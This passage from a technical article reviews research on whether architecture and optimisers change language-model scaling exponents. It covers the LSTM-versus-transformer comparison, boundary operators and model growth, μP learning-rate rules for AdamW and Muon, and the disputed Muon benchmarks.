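Part of this difference probably comes from incomplete training. Gradient descent ran for 2,000 steps at every size, while the natural gradient solved the problem directly. Since the problem is a linear regression, gradient descent should approach a similar solution if it runs for long enough, but the larger networks may have been further from converging. Lee and colleagues avoided this by comparing optimisers at the best settings for each amount of data, which may explain why the two models lead to opposite conclusions.

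Ramani and Jain caution that the effect may not carry over to language models. They studied networks that don't learn features, and they leave open whether the difference would persist at scale.

### Transformers and older recurrent networks

The clearest evidence that architecture matters comes from comparing transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks common in language modelling before them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much more compute an LSTM needs to reach the same loss as a transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much at a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 times as much at 2.5 above it.

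This could be because an LSTM's state has a fixed size, which may limit how much it benefits from long-distance correlations in text. The theory based on the statistics of text assumes that a model makes good use of all the text available to it.

Gundlach and colleagues reversed four later changes to the transformer, including those to the activation function and the type of normalisation, and the scaling exponent stayed nearly the same. The gain from replacing SGD with Adam also seemed constant across scales.

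The gain from a change in training can grow with scale even if the exponents in the loss formula stay the same. Developers who followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice to increase model size faster than data would move further from the best allocation as their compute budgets grew. The benefit of switching to the Chinchilla rule therefore increases with compute, although the same formula describes both choices.

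Gundlach and colleagues used these results to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Extrapolating to a large training run of 2023, they could account for a factor of 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

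The experiments used models with only 1.6 to 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is very long. The researchers also found little guidance on how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Measured progress depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts transformers appear to gain 63% in efficiency each year as budgets grow when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers is a constant factor of two.

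### Models that grow during training

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found smaller changes within the transformer family. They divided the network into a first group of layers, a core and a final group. Before each pass through the core, and again before the final group, a boundary operator replaces the internal vector h with

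Norm(h) + αe

where e is the output of the first group and α sets its weight. Normalising h keeps the sum of layer outputs from growing, and adding e reminds later layers of the input.

In the version with model growth, training starts with two copies of the core. The number doubles to four between half and four fifths of the way through, and all the copies then learn separately. The table shows how many times more compute a standard transformer needs to reach the same loss.

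| Change to the standard transformer | At 10^18 FLOPs | At 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| More layers only | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| More layers and boundary operator | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| More layers, boundary operator and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The last three gains increase with scale, as they would if the exponent were higher, but the implied change in the exponent is small. A gain that rises from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold increase in compute corresponds to an exponent about 4% higher, such as 0.173 instead of 0.167.

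Chen and colleagues also trained a 7.4-billion-parameter growing model with about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, eight times the largest budget used for fitting. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. They estimate that a standard transformer would need 1.8 times as much compute to match it, but they extrapolated the standard transformer's loss at that budget.

These results partly agree with Liu and Gore. Using the same weights for every pass through the core required 8% more compute at 10^18 FLOPs and 6% more at 10^20, so looping mainly changed a coefficient. The advantages of the boundary operator and growth increased with scale, which is harder to reconcile with fixed exponents unless those advantages level off at larger scales.

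Chen and colleagues suspect that the boundary operator helps because deeper transformers waste a larger share of their layers, and larger models are deeper. This conflicts with the earlier finding that models of different sizes use about the same share of their layers. If Chen and colleagues are right, ordinary pre-norm transformers may have a slightly worse scaling exponent than they could.

The result is also very sensitive to tuning. When Chen and colleagues used the standard transformer's settings to train the model with the boundary operator, its loss with eight layers rose by only 0.0078, but across all sizes this was enough to remove the improvement in the exponent. They therefore tuned each architecture separately, and further tuning changed the compute factors by at most 3%.

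### How the learning rate should change with width

Tuning every setting at every size takes too much compute when models are large. Maximal-update parametrisation, or μP, is a set of rules for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates with width, so that each update changes the features inside the network by about the same amount at every width. Researchers can then tune a narrow model and use the results for a wide one.

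One output of a hidden layer is y = Σ wⱼxⱼ, where each of the n inputs has size about 1. The initial weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum is about √n times the size of a typical weight. To keep y at about size 1, the initial weights should be proportional to 1/√n.

Adam changes each weight by about η, and the signs of these changes match the signs of the inputs, at least for a single training example. Their effects on y therefore add up instead of cancelling, and y changes by about ηn. To keep the change in y constant as n grows, the learning rate must be proportional to 1/n.

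Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 therefore means dividing the initial weights by 4 and the hidden-layer learning rate by 16. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes y by about 0.26 at width 256 and by about 4.1 at width 4,096. The second change is larger than y itself. Dividing the rate by 16 brings the change at width 4,096 back to about 0.26.

The embedding and readout need different rules. A token's embedding is a single row of a table, with no sum over the width, so its learning rate can stay the same as the width grows. The readout does sum over the width, so its learning rate should also fall as 1/n. Its initial weights should be proportional to 1/n rather than 1/√n, because training aligns them with the vectors they multiply.

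Muon also needs a different rule. For a square matrix, its basic update U doesn't change the length of a vector, so y changes by about η at any width. The rescaled version used in large models multiplies U by 0.2 × √n. Its learning rate should then be proportional to 1/√n, so in the example it should be divided by 4 instead of 16. AdamW's rule would make the rate four times too low at the larger width. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had tried to apply the theory developed for AdamW directly to Muon.

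### When a mistuned rate looks like a different exponent

The best learning rate depends on more than width. In one of the two architectures that Wang and colleagues studied, it fell as M^(−0.408) D^(−0.152), where M is the compute per token and D is the amount of training data. Increasing both tenfold therefore lowers the best rate by a factor of about 3.6.

By their formula, if a model with about one billion parameters and 17 billion training tokens used the best learning rate for a model ten times smaller, with a tenth of the data, its loss would rise by about 0.02. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, offsetting that rise would take roughly 17% more compute. The boundary operator's advantage grew by only 12% over the same range of compute, so such an error could hide that growth or create a similar effect where none exists.

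The dispute about Muon may be an example. Ramani and Jain describe two conflicting sets of results. In Wen, Hall and colleagues' benchmark of models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's advantage over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times to about 1.1 times. If data also grew tenfold, this fall would make Muon's data exponent appear about 0.03 lower than AdamW's.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. According to Chen and colleagues, Muon kept an advantage of about 40% across scales when the hyperparameters were adjusted correctly for model size. Ramani and Jain report that this group's results cover models from roughly 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The two sets of experiments cover nearly the same sizes, so scale alone can't explain the disagreement.

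Tuning is a plausible explanation, because Wen and colleagues didn't repeat their full search for the largest models. But a poorly scaled learning rate for Muon would make its advantage shrink, while a poorly scaled learning rate for AdamW would make Muon's advantage persist or grow. To settle the question, one group would have to tune both optimisers equally thoroughly at every size.

### What researchers have tested in language models

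The table shows where the main claims come from.

| Claim | Type of model | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers have a better exponent than LSTMs | Language models | 1.6 to 29 million parameters |
| Growth and boundary operators raise the exponent | Language models | 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, plus one larger run |
| One set of exponents works for five optimisers | Language models | 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters |
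| Tuned optimisers share a data exponent of 1/3 | One softmax layer | 128 possible outputs |
| The natural gradient raises the exponent | Random features | 200 to 5,000 features |

The language-model experiments covered here do not establish whether AdamW and Muon have different scaling exponents. For now, the simpler assumption is that the advantage of one over the other stays constant with scale. Architecture probably can change the exponent, given the LSTM results, but the differences among transformers are small.

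Small differences could still matter to developers. Chen and colleagues estimate that a modern pre-training run uses 10^25 FLOPs, about 100,000 times the largest budget in their table. If their fitted laws held at that scale, a standard transformer would need 2.7 times as much compute as one that grows during training.
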